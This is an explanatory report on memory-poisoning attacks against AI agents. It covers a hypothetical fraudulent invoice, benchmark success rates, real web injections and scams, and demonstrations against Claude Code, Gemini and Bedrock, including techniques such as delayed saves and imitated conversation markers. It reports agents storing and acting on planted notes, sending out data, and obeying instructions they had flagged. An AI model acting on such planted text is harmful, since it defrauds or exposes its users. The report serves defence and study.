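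For five weeks the manager asks about wax prices and delivery dates and sees nothing unusual. On 17 March the supplier discovers the break-in and restores its page, but this does not remove the note from the agent's memory store. The attacker's original sentence now survives only in the candle company's log of the 3 March session, if it keeps one, and perhaps in a web archive.

On 7 April an invoice for £1,840 arrives in the supplier's name, with the attacker's bank details. It contains no instructions to the agent, so a scan for prompt injection finds nothing. The manager asks the assistant to deal with the week's invoices, and the memory search returns the note because the invoice names the supplier. If the search had returned only a few entries and others had matched better, it would have left out the note and the invoice would have gone to the finance director. The note is one sentence,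 listed among the things the assistant knows about its suppliers, and nothing else from the page appears in this session.

The company's rule requires approval, and the note appears to supply it, so the assistant pays. This assistant has correctly applied its operator's rule to a false premise, whereas the shop's returns agent obeyed a stranger's order. The manager sees a tidy report of seven invoices paid and one sent to the finance director.

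In one *MemHarmBench* test case (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a note told an agent to use a different company in future expense summaries. The researchers removed the note, and in a new session the agent wrote a complete summary that named the wrong company as the recipient of a reimbursement. In more than half of the cases where an agent had kept the planted rule, the attacker's choice appeared in finished work with no visible irregularity. The researchers had asked the agents to adopt a working convention in the earlier session, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents keep a sentence they merely come across.

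The manager discovers the fraud when she realises that nobody ordered £1,840 worth of boxes. If she asks the assistant why it paid, it may well reply that the supplier's invoices are pre-approved, since, as Schneider warns, an agent can justify its behaviour from the planted memory. She can find the note in the assistant's memory, but it doesn't show which page it came from. Whether an investigator could still identify the page depends largely on the company's logs.

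The 7 April session may also have added notes to memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes agents whose memory system updates its store from each session's record when the session ends, so the effects of a false memory can accumulate. Here, the new note might be that the assistant paid this supplier without asking the finance director and the payment went through. Deleting the original note would not remove this false precedent, which the assistant would have written itself.

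## How often do memory attacks work on current agents?

Pulipaka and colleagues measured how often memory attacks succeed at writing, retrieval and use separately, because a single success rate can hide the stage at which most attacks fail. In May 2026 they reported results for six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The experiment shows more clearly than any other what a success rate depends on, though all six models now have successors and the Gray Swan results suggest that later models may resist better.

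### Planting the false memory

To test the writing stage, the researchers paired 700 documents with false memories. The documents included news articles, legal filings, patents and computer code. In 500 pairs, the false memory would change how an assistant talks to its user, for instance by inventing a preference for some brand. In the other 200, it would change what an agent does, such as where it sends backups. The attack used one reusable piece of text that could carry any of these memories. The text came from an automated search in which one language model proposed versions and another criticised the failures.

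When the models saved their own notes, GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 99.8% of the conversational cases and 91.5% of the cases about agent actions, while Sonnet 4.6 stored it in 64.2% and 6.5%. The rates fell to 75.0% and 46.5% for GPT-5.5, and to 13.6% and 5.5% for Sonnet 4.6, when a separate program called a memory manager saved the notes. The manager received only the user's request and the model's reply, so it could store the false memory only if the reply contained it.

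The models also responded differently when they stored nothing. In the agent-action cases where this happened, Sonnet 4.6 openly refused 61% of the time, often telling the user that the document contained a planted instruction. GPT-5.5 openly refused in 2% of such cases and otherwise answered the user's question. Either response stops the attack, but only an open refusal can warn the user that the document is hostile.

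Success rates depend heavily on the quality of the attack. An older attack, which hides the false memory in an invented user review, got GPT-5.5 to store it in only 4.2% of the conversational cases, compared with 79.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Testing GPT-5.5 with that attack alone would wrongly suggest that it is nearly immune. Wording also matters: in a smaller test without defences, GPT-5.4 stored the memory 97.5% of the time when the planted text explicitly asked it to, and 8.3% of the time when the text only hinted.

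### From a stored note to a harmful action

For the later stages, the researchers started new sessions without the hostile document. Half of the new requests were on a subject related to the false memory. The agent tasks ran in simulated workspaces built with OpenClaw. The table gives the results for agent actions when a memory manager wrote the notes and a separate model chose which ones to load. The last two rows show the success rates of the stages multiplied together.

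| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| False memory written | 46.5% | 5.5% |
| Retrieved for a related request | 96% | 94% |
| Acted on, if loaded, in a related task | 79% | 60% |
| Retrieved for an unrelated request | 13% | 14% |
| Acted on, if loaded, in an unrelated task | 13% | 6% |
| **Estimated success, related request** | **about 35%** | **about 3%** |
| **Estimated success, unrelated request** | **about 0.8%** | **about 0.05%** |

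For GPT-5.5 and a related request, the calculation is

0.465 × 0.96 × 0.79 ≈ 0.35,

and for Sonnet 4.6 it is 0.055 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.03.

These are estimates, because the rates come from separate tests. The tests of the later stages gave the models notes that they might never have written. The researchers made these notes by asking each model directly to save the harmful aim, and where a model refused, they used a note from a more compliant one. Sonnet 4.6 failed to save the aim in more than two-fifths of the agent cases, so its 60% rate partly reflects how it treats notes that it would have refused to write.

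Pulipaka and colleagues also ran the attack from start to finish on five of the models, with 100 related agent tasks for each. Success rates ranged from 3% for Sonnet 4.6 to 66% for Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 came out at 65%, nearly twice the estimate above. Almost all of the difference comes from the writing stage, where GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 79% of these runs. That is much closer to the 91.5% rate when it saves its own notes than to the 46.5% used in the estimate, so the manager in these runs probably only chose which notes to load. Redoing the calculation with 91.5% gives 69%, close to the measured 65%.

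Sonnet's 3% rate comes from three successful attacks, in each of which the agent retrieved the note and acted on it. When the attacker could try several texts, the rate rose to 8% for Sonnet and 68% for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 differ far more in how often they save a false memory than in how often it affects them afterwards. In the table, GPT-5.5's notes were more than eight times as likely to contain the false memory as Sonnet 4.6's. Once a note was in the store, it affected a related task about 76% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 56% for Sonnet 4.6. A model that is good at refusing to save hostile notes therefore offers much less protection if one arrives by another route, such as a colleague's edit to a shared file. Memories intended to leak data were among the hardest to plant when the models saved their own notes, but once they were in the context, every model acted on them more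 often than on any other kind.

The low rates for unrelated requests depend on the software being selective about which notes it loads. When the researchers replaced the model that selects notes with an embedding search, the search returned the false agent memory for at least 98% of unrelated requests, even when limited to five of the 40 to 60 notes in the store. When the software always loaded every note, the attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 11% of unrelated tasks.

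### The same model in different software

The researchers then tested whether these rates reflect the models or the software around them. They reconstructed the software around OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's assistants, including the system prompt, the memory tool, and the way an uploaded document appears in the context. They ran a model from each company in all three setups on 100 document pairs, half with conversational aims and half with agent aims. The test covered only the writing stage.

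| Model | GPT-style software | Claude-style software | Gemini-style software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

Of the three models, GPT-5.5 is one of the most vulnerable in its own company's software and the least vulnerable in either of the others. Vulnerability depends on the combination of model and software, so it makes little sense to call GPT-5.5 itself vulnerable or safe. The model still matters, since in the GPT-style software Sonnet 4.6 stored 56% of the agent-action memories, compared with 94% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

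The swap changed every part of the software at once, so it can't show which part made the difference. The way documents were displayed may have mattered, since the GPT-style software put a document's text into the context with no visible wrapper, while the other two enclosed it in labels. The Claude-style prompt also warned that stored memories might be malicious.

The setups are reconstructions, partly from leaked system prompts, so Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks per company on the live websites. All of these attacks had already succeeded in the lab. They worked 24 times on ChatGPT, 24 on Claude, 22 on Kimi and 16 on Gemini. These results show that attacks that succeed in the lab usually work on the real products too, but not how often a new attack would succeed.

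The choice of memory manager also mattered. The researchers gave the same conversations to five small models acting as the manager. Across all the conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the false memory in 24% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the manager in the main experiment, in 64%. On the conversations with GPT-5.5, the rates were 11% and 53%. If the rate for agent actions fell in the same proportion, switching from Flash-Lite to Haiku 4.5 would reduce the 35% estimate above to about 8%, with no change to the model that talks to the user.

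Dash and colleagues found a similar effect in two complete agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B with default settings. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases covering the six classes of attack described earlier. On average, OpenClaw wrote the attacker's note to memory in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. When the note was in memory, it influenced a later response 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

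Most of that difference comes from the later stages. In the attack that waits for the user's next routine reply, OpenClaw wrote the note 68% of the time and Hermes 76%. But the note then influenced 14% of later responses in OpenClaw, which has to search for its notes, and 93% in Hermes, which loads them automatically.

Dash and colleagues acknowledge that MPBench might give different rates with a different model. They also acknowledge that, for emails, Slack messages and web pages, they placed the hostile text next to the user's request and labelled it untrusted. A real agent would fetch the text itself, perhaps with no label, so the rates in ordinary use could well be higher.

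### Attacks by email

Many personal assistants read incoming mail without being asked, so an attacker may need only the user's email address. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested such attacks with emails and calendar invitations in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. In one example, the attacker emails a false claim that a colleague has a new address. The agent saves the claim, and weeks later the user's message to the colleague goes to the attacker.

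One study adapted five published memory systems to work as an office assistant and ran each with four language models. Each agent began with memories from a simulated working week. Across 16 scenarios, run five times each, the agents stored the false content about 98% of the time, and it changed their behaviour about 60% of the time.

The 98% is high mainly because most of these systems save every event, either whole or as a summary, so the model never decides whether to keep an email. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform what they receive before saving it, were below 100%. They also retrieved the false memory less often, with rates as low as 57%. In Pulipaka and colleagues' test, the attack had to persuade a model to save something. Sonnet 4.6's 5.5% and the 98% here therefore measure different things, although both papers count the result as a successful injection.

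An attacker who uses email also benefits if the user never learns of the new memory. One test case in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) is a false note about the user's daily payment limit. All five of the paper's standard injection attacks include a request to save the note without mentioning it.

### Many tasks, and a fuller memory

Over months of use, a false note in an assistant's memory has many chances to do harm, but it also gets buried under other notes. *MemoryDojo*, from November 2026, measures both effects. It combines office, travel, banking and messaging tasks into 155 runs of 3 to 60 sessions each. The attacker's text appears once, in the result of one tool call, and the agent then continues its ordinary work. The paper tests five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer model than those in the other experiments on stored notes.

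When all the tasks in a run were the same kind of work, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. The rates rose to between 30% and 71% when another model had refined the attack text for each system. In the session where the agent first read the unrefined text, it obeyed 21% to 25% of the time, whichever memory system it had. With A-MEM, which links notes to one another, the attack succeeded later in nearly half of runs, so it was more likely to work at some later point than when the agent first read the text.

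As noted in the previous section, later sessions are not independent, and the results for Letta, another of the five systems, show how strong the dependence can be. With the unrefined text, the attack succeeded in 15% of later tasks. A run had seven or eight later tasks on average, so if each had an independent 15% chance, about 70% of runs would include at least one success. Only 17% did, because the successes were concentrated in a few runs where the attack worked in task after task. This is probably because Letta keeps a block of core memory permanently in the context, so a false note that gets into the block is present for every task.

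The last 31 runs began with a memory that already held about 48 ordinary conversations. All five systems retrieved the false note less often than in similar runs that started with an empty memory. The note affected later tasks in 45% of runs with Memora and 31% with A-MEM, but the runs were long and only about 5% of individual tasks went wrong. With Letta, the attack never succeeded after the session in which the agent read the text. *MemoryDojo* suggests that existing memories may influence what Letta promotes to its core block, which would have kept the false note out.

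Dong and colleagues reported very high success rates for MINJA, an attack in which one user plants false records in a memory that other users share. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), which studies agents that look up patients' health records, argues that such work has mostly used idealised conditions: a nearly empty memory, few attacking queries and fixed retrieval settings. The results for the full memories support the criticism about nearly empty memory, at least for attacks that arrive in a document. A false record competes with everything else that resembles the user's question, and a busy hospital system would hold a lot of similar material.

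Dong and colleagues' partial answer is that a MINJA attacker has an account and can plant records at any time, including just before the victim asks a question. This defeats a system that gives less weight to old records, but it doesn't help when many genuine records match the question better. Torres and colleagues raise a different objection, that attacks like MINJA are impractical because the attacker would need the user's credentials. That is a fair point about a personal assistant with its own memory, but not about an agent whose users share a memory, as in Claude Tag.

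### When the attacker edits the memory directly

Some memories are ordinary files that other people can change, so an attacker can edit them directly instead of getting the agent to save malicious content. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura and Güler, 2026) studied the project files that coding agents load at the start of every session. For 12 classes of security weakness, the researchers wrote two malicious files, one presenting the removal of safety checks as good engineering practice and one demanding it. They tested two agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenCode with two Chinese models, on 36 programming tasks with and without the files.

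Claude Code mentioned the file in about two-thirds of its final messages. OpenCode mentioned it almost only in its reasoning, which programmers are less likely to read. More worryingly, some agents that flagged the file as an attack wrote vulnerable code anyway, so warnings are a poor measure of safety. Pulipaka and colleagues counted open refusals only where the agent had stored nothing, so their 61% for Sonnet 4.6 avoids this problem, which would affect any experiment that counted every warning as a successful defence.

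### Why the rates cannot be ranked

| Experiment | What was tested | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues, start to finish | Five models from early 2026 | The agent acts on the false memory in one related task | 3–66% |
| Dash and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B in two agents | The agent stores the note, and one related response reflects it | About 5% and 43% (calculated from the separate rates) |
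| Torres and colleagues | Four models, each with five memory systems | The agent stores the content; the content then changes its behaviour | About 98%; about 60% |
| *MemoryDojo*, refined attack text | GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems | At least one later task in a long run goes the attacker's way | 30–71% |

The last column doesn't establish that the attack in *MemoryDojo* is stronger than the one in MPBench, because the two tests count success differently. A run in *MemoryDojo* can include dozens of later tasks, and one success is enough, whereas MPBench gives each stored note a single chance. The agents also start with different memories. Torres and colleagues gave theirs a week of memories, and one group of runs in *MemoryDojo* had nearly fifty earlier conversations. The attacks differ in strength as well, which can matter a lot, as the gap between 4.2% and 99.8% for GPT-5.5 shows.

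Letta had very different results in two of these experiments. Torres and colleagues found that with GPT-5.4 mini and a DeepSeek model, all five memory systems, including Letta, retrieved the false memory at least 79% of the time. In the *MemoryDojo* runs that began with a full memory, Letta retrieved the false memory in that experiment for 8% of later tasks. Letta could look dangerous or safe to a buyer comparing memory products, depending on which figure they used.

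"Success" also covers very different amounts of harm. In their conversational tests, Pulipaka and colleagues counted a false memory as used if it had any detectable influence on the reply, such as an unrequested mention of a brand. False memories influenced GPT-5.5's replies in 27% of conversations, and strongly in 18.5%. In the agent tests, success meant that the agent carried out or attempted the attacker's action, such as uploading a backup to the attacker's server. Success rates also varied by the agent's job. When the false memory was already in the context, agents working as server administrators followed it in 90% of cases, and agents managing social media in 9%.

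Comparisons within one experiment are much more reliable, because the attack and the scoring stay the same while one thing changes. They show that changing the software can move the attack success rate as much as changing the model. To learn how exposed its own agent is, an operator would have to test that agent with its actual model, memory system and settings, and with a memory about as full as it will be in use.

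## What attacks have been seen outside the laboratory?

Researchers staged nearly all the attacks measured so far, writing the hostile text themselves and often building the agent that read it. Evidence from outside the laboratory is of two kinds. Investigators have found instructions that people planted for their own purposes in real emails, on public websites and on a customer's computer. Researchers have also hijacked products in public use, told the makers and published their findings. The planted instructions show that somebody attempted an attack, and the demonstrations show that an attack was possible at the time, but neither is enough to show that a victim was harmed.

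News coverage often blurs these differences. In September 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can "Poison" Their Memories* described a study of 2,614 simulated attacks. The study's main finding was that some slow attacks looked normal at every step and became apparent only in later interactions. This is useful to people who test agents, but it is a laboratory result, not an observation of real hackers.

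### Companies that wanted to be remembered

The best-documented attempts to plant memories in ordinary people's assistants come from businesses. In February 2026, Microsoft described a practice it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, a link that opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in from the web address. On the sites in Microsoft's report, the request for a summary also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it first. Clicking the button produced a summary and perhaps a new entry in the assistant's memory. Readers could see the whole address beforehand by hovering over the button.

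These links avoid one of the defences described earlier. Text that an assistant fetches from a web page arrives as a tool result, which has no authority under the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, but text from one of these links arrives as the user's own message. OpenAI's example of a pasted article has the same problem, but in that case the user at least chose the text, while here the company wrote it and the reader only clicked a link.

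Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found over 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipe sites. Every prompt included wording meant to make its effect last beyond the conversation. The most aggressive ones tried to store complete marketing copy, with product features and selling points. One promoted a domain easily confused with a well-known website, and another came from a security company. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including website plugins, whose makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

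According to Microsoft, every case involved a real business, and none involved hackers or scammers. These businesses are much easier to identify than the thief in the candle company example. A note that promotes a company has to name it, so the note shows who stood to gain. The company's intent is harder to establish, since a site owner who installed a plugin may not have known what instructions its button contained.

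Microsoft counted prompts but gives no figure for how many people clicked, how many memories changed or how many decisions the changed memories affected. It provides a search that lets corporate customers list the employees who clicked such links. The harms in its report are hypothetical. In one example, a finance director commits millions to a cloud supplier weeks after clicking a button on a blog. In another, a small business puts its reserves into cryptocurrency and fails.

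There is some evidence that the technique can work. After Microsoft's walk-through with a fictional website, the assistant's memory listed the site as a trusted source. Microsoft says results varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported in Copilot, its own assistant.

The count of 31 companies trying this is probably too low, because the review covered only two months of links in email that Microsoft could see. The count also does not show how many succeeded.

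### Hidden instructions on live websites

Most hidden instructions on the web have nothing to do with memory, and many are not attacks in the usual sense. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a public archive's snapshot from October 2025, for phrases typical of prompt injection. After excluding tutorials and news articles, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Adding results from two services that index internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections. The table sorts them by apparent aim, with some counted under more than one.

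| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it output nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Exposing bots, for example in sign-up forms | 3,096 |
| Overriding the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Extracting secrets or the system prompt | 13 |

Site operators wrote about four-fifths of the injections in the archive. Many were trying to keep AI companies from collecting their content, using the same technique a thief would. The most common template is a request for random numbers.

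These injections rarely worked. The researchers gave 13 models the pages containing 100 of them, each in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate reached 8% for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden. In six runs the model pointed out the instruction but obeyed it anyway, much as some programming agents did with malicious project files.

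The search could find only wording that resembled known attacks. It would have missed plausible false facts, such as a wrong bank account number, and pages that show their hostile text only to agents. Its count of 13 attempts to extract secrets therefore includes only the crude ones.

Google scanned several snapshots of the same archive and found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as attributing most of what it found to individual site authors running experiments or pranks. Some pages contained commands for AI assistants to delete all the files on a user's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to succeed. The security firm Forcepoint ran its own search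 and also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaign. It did find the same templates on several domains, which suggested to its researchers that somebody was supplying tools.

A few pages are clearly the work of criminals. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a page that sold "military" sunglasses at a fake discount. Hidden text on the page, meant for AI systems that check advertisements, presented the advertisement as already approved. The attacker needed to get past the checker to reach the intended victims, the people who would see the advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an ad checker in actual use. It graded the attacks it found by what the attacker wanted, because it had little information about which ones had worked.

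### Two scams and a disputed loss

In July 2026 Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two more criminal campaigns. In the first, attackers built a website that looked like the documentation for programming software and pushed it up the search results. They used hidden text to tell agents that fixing an error required a $3 licence, and to direct them to a card payment page or a cryptocurrency wallet. The buyer received a fake licence key. The page also showed the offer to human visitors, so the scam didn't depend on agents. Zscaler found ten code repositories by the same attacker that linked to similar sites.

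The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told agents to treat the fake site as the official one and to rank it first in searches. An agent that followed these instructions might send its user to the fake site, and might keep doing so for months if it saved the claim to memory.

Zscaler then ran its own agent on both sites with 26 different models. Two of Meta's Llama models and two of Google's Gemini models made the payment. No model accepted the fake DeBank site when it also had the real one for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it was the only page supplied. The websites are evidence of real attempts, but the model results come from an isolated test with no real money and an agent that had no spending limit, although Zscaler calls them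 "measurable real-world impact".

Zscaler did not find a victim. The wallet in the first campaign had received payments, but they were larger than the price of the fake licence, so Zscaler suspects that the attacker had used it in earlier schemes. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its AI incident monitor, nevertheless describes the campaigns as "resulting in financial losses". A count of harms based on that monitor would include one that Zscaler's investigation does not support.

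Reports in August described attack tools for sale. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) drew on July research by the security company Proofpoint, whose *Notes from Underground* describes what its researchers found on closed criminal forums. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month for software that hides instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. The invitations are the most worrying, because some calendars add them without the recipient accepting, and an assistant may read them when it summarises the week. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts whether an agent would obey the text in one of the PDF files. The listings show that sellers expect demand, but they are weaker evidence of attacks than a known victim would be.

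TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes something closer to a completed attack. In October, the firm Forever Security found a hostile instruction file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Programming agents load such files when they start work in a folder, as they do the project files described earlier. This one was disguised as engineering notes and contained instructions to install malware and send out the tokens that keep a user logged in. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage. It could not establish how the file arrived, but suspects that a compromised website made the browser download it. Its researchers reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code, and think the vendors have nothing to patch because the agents are meant to follow such files.

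None of these investigations identified a person or company that lost money or data because of instructions hidden on a web page. Agents have played a part in other confirmed harm, namely the theft involving the chatbot Grok and the cryptocurrency agent Bankr, and the intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Three demonstrations against real products

Security researchers have shown that they could poison the memory of products from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. Only Anthropic changed its product in response.

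Cisco's researchers gave the name MemoryTrap to their attack on Claude Code. It began with an ordinary request to set up somebody else's project. Claude Code offered to install the software packages the project needed, and the user approved. Packages of this kind can run their own code during installation, a weakness attackers knew about long before AI agents. The hostile package used this weakness to overwrite the memory files of every project on the computer. It also changed the settings so that the agent's memory would switch back on if the user had turned it off.

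The poisoned notes then affected every project and every session, even after a restart. Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin each reply with a set phrase, and Claude complied every time. Cisco then planted notes that presented bad security practice as a project requirement. When a researcher asked where to store a secret key, Claude recommended putting it in the project's shared code, gave no warning and offered to set up the files.

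The attacker could already run code on the programmer's computer, which is enough to do a great deal of damage. The memory files gave the attacker a way to stay, through text that looks like the programmer's own notes and can carry insecure code to colleagues.

Anthropic removed users' memories from Claude Code's system prompt in version 2.1.50. Help Net Security describes the weakness as remediated, while Cisco says the change significantly reduces it. A poisoned note now has less authority, but a script that runs with the user's permissions can still edit the memory file. Anthropic told Cisco that this is intended. It fully trusts the machine's user and any script running as that user, and holds users ultimately responsible for checking the packages they install. In Cisco's demonstration, the user's check was approving a suggestion from Claude.

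Johann Rehberger's attack on Google's Gemini assistant needed no code on the victim's computer. He used the delayed save described earlier to get around Gemini's rule against using its memory tool while processing untrusted material. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* recounts how he uploaded a document about Albert Einstein that contained a hidden instruction and asked for a summary. The summary ended by offering to tell him more. When he accepted, Gemini treated the reply as permission and stored several false claims about him, including that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat.

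Rehberger reported this to Google in December 2024 and published it in February 2025. Google rated the likelihood and impact as low, and left open whether it would fix the weakness. Google's view has some merit, since the victim has to open a hostile document, continue the conversation and overlook a notice that Gemini has saved something. Rehberger replies that the effect on one person could still be serious, and that hidden instructions will become harder to notice as models produce and read longer texts.

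Google had known about the delaying trick for more than a year by then. According to Techzine, it had responded to an earlier attack by limiting how Gemini displays links, which closed the known way of leaking data, but had done nothing about the delay. SafeBreach (2026) describes how its researchers also used the trick against Gemini when Google's protections stopped a planted instruction from immediately starting an unrelated agent.

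Amazon Bedrock Agents is a service that lets companies build their own agents. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* demonstrates an attack on a travel assistant that the researchers built on the service with memory switched on. The attacker had no access to the assistant but persuaded a user to give it the address of a web page. The page contained invisible text aimed at the model that summarises each session. The text imitated the markers around the conversation, so the model treated part of the page as its own instructions. The assistant's reply to the user showed nothing odd, but the stored summary now contained the attacker's orders.

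Bedrock adds these summaries to the agent's system instructions in later sessions, and a company can keep them for up to 365 days. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking correctly. It also sent the details to the attacker by including them in the address of a web page it requested. Each user had a separate memory, so the attack affected only the person who supplied the link.

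Amazon welcomed the research but did not treat the finding as a flaw to fix. It said customers are responsible for switching on the prompt-attack filter in its Guardrails feature, which it considered effective protection. Unit 42, which had left Guardrails off, agrees that the platform itself has no vulnerability and attributes the problem to language models' inability to reliably tell harmless input from hostile input. It also accepts that Amazon's protections would stop this attack, though it publishes no test with them switched on. Other attacks might still get through, since even the best filter that Dash and colleagues tried missed many of theirs.

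### How common criminal use is

Criminals do not yet seem to use memory poisoning widely. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, from 3 November 2026, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, says that the people demonstrating it are mainly security researchers and that organisations still have time to prepare. Proofpoint similarly found in July that research and speculation accounted for the vast majority of reports about prompt injection as a whole. Security companies have a commercial interest in making threats sound urgent, so these assessments are more credible than their warnings.

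Proofpoint suggests that criminals have little reason to adopt new methods while deceiving people still works so well, but it expects that to change as companies give agents more to do. The tools on sale in July and the file that Forever Security found in October fit that expectation, although neither involved an assistant's stored memories.

Few cases are known partly because they would also be hard to recognise. Kasabji points out that a memory attack may involve no malware, stolen password or compromised account for ordinary security software to detect. If someone defrauded a real company in the way described for the candle company, its accountant would probably report a false invoice, and the memory poisoning would go unnoticed unless somebody read the agent's notes.

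## What could the developer, the operator and the user have done to prevent it?

Each party in the candle company example had a chance to prevent the £1,840 loss. The developer could have trained a model less likely to store a stranger's claim as a fact. The candle company, as operator, could have made the payment tool reject payments to any bank account it had never paid before. The office manager, as user, could have read the assistant's notes. People tend to blame whoever could have prevented a harm without giving up too much, so it matters how well each defence works and how much useful work it stops the agent from doing.

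### Training the model and guarding its memory

Only the developer can change how a model treats planted instructions, unless the operator runs a model with public weights. Developers' efforts have had uneven results so far. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's August 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones.

Documents often contain instructions that the user needs to know about, such as a supplier's request to send orders by email, and a model trained to resist injected instructions may skip these too. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) measures this effect on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. A method called SecAlign cut the rate at which the model obeyed instructions in the data from 49.1% to 0.7%. The model ignored the data more often, in 26.1% of cases instead of 7.7%, but it also processed the data faithfully more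 often, so the method was a net improvement. Another method, ASIDE, cut obedience to 5.7% but reduced faithful processing from 50.2% to 39.6%.

Developers can also place a second check between the agent and its tools. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier examines each action before it runs and blocks those that look destructive or send data outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test, commissioned from Trajectory Labs, that ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average without the classifier and never with it. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, they succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer. A reviewer therefore helps most when the agent's model is weaker against injection. The comparison between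 the two companies is less reliable, since Anthropic paid for the test and OpenAI had updated its reviewer by the time the results came out.

The developer of an assistant usually also decides when its memory tool accepts a write. Google barred Gemini from saving memories while it handled untrusted material, but the rule failed because Rehberger's hidden instruction took effect only after the user's next reply. A stricter rule could block every save while outside text remains in the context. That would close the loophole, but a user who opened one web page could save nothing for the rest of the session.

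### Warnings and labels in the prompt

An operator that can't retrain the model can still tell it what to distrust. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this on models that save their own notes, first with a simple warning in the system prompt against forming memories from outside content. The warning stopped every attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.5 still stored the false memory in 94.6% of the conversational cases.

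The researchers then used GEPA, an automated method for improving prompts, to rewrite the warning until it resisted attacks better. Separately, they combined the simple warning with marking, which encloses outside text in labelled tags and reminds the model not to save anything from inside them. The table shows how often each model still stored the false memory in the conversational cases. For the adaptive attack, they searched again for effective attack wording, this time with access to the defended prompt.

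| Model | Optimised warning | Optimised warning, adaptive attack | Warning and marking | Warning and marking, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 16.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.4% | 25.2% | 68.2% | 56.4% |

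Without any defence, the rates had been between 64% and 99.8%. A few sentences in the prompt therefore brought memory writes to zero or nearly zero on Sonnet and Gemini, even against the adaptive attack. On Kimi K2.6, though, the adaptive attack raised the rate from 6.2% to 64.6%, so an operator that had tested only the original attack would have badly misjudged its protection. (For the adaptive attack on DeepSeek with the optimised warning, the paper gives 21.8% in its text and 25.2% in its results table.)

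No single prompt was best for every model. Adding marking solved the problem on Kimi, but with the same combination DeepSeek still stored more than half of the false memories. An operator that switches to a cheaper model would have to test its defences again. In a few cases the adaptive attack did worse than the original, so the search had not found the best attack, and a more persistent attacker might do better than any figure in the table.

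These prompts did little to reduce the models' usefulness. With either version of the warning, the models still reliably saved memories when users asked them to. The test covered only direct requests, so it doesn't show whether a warned model would still save a useful fact from a document.

### Why injection filters miss memory attacks

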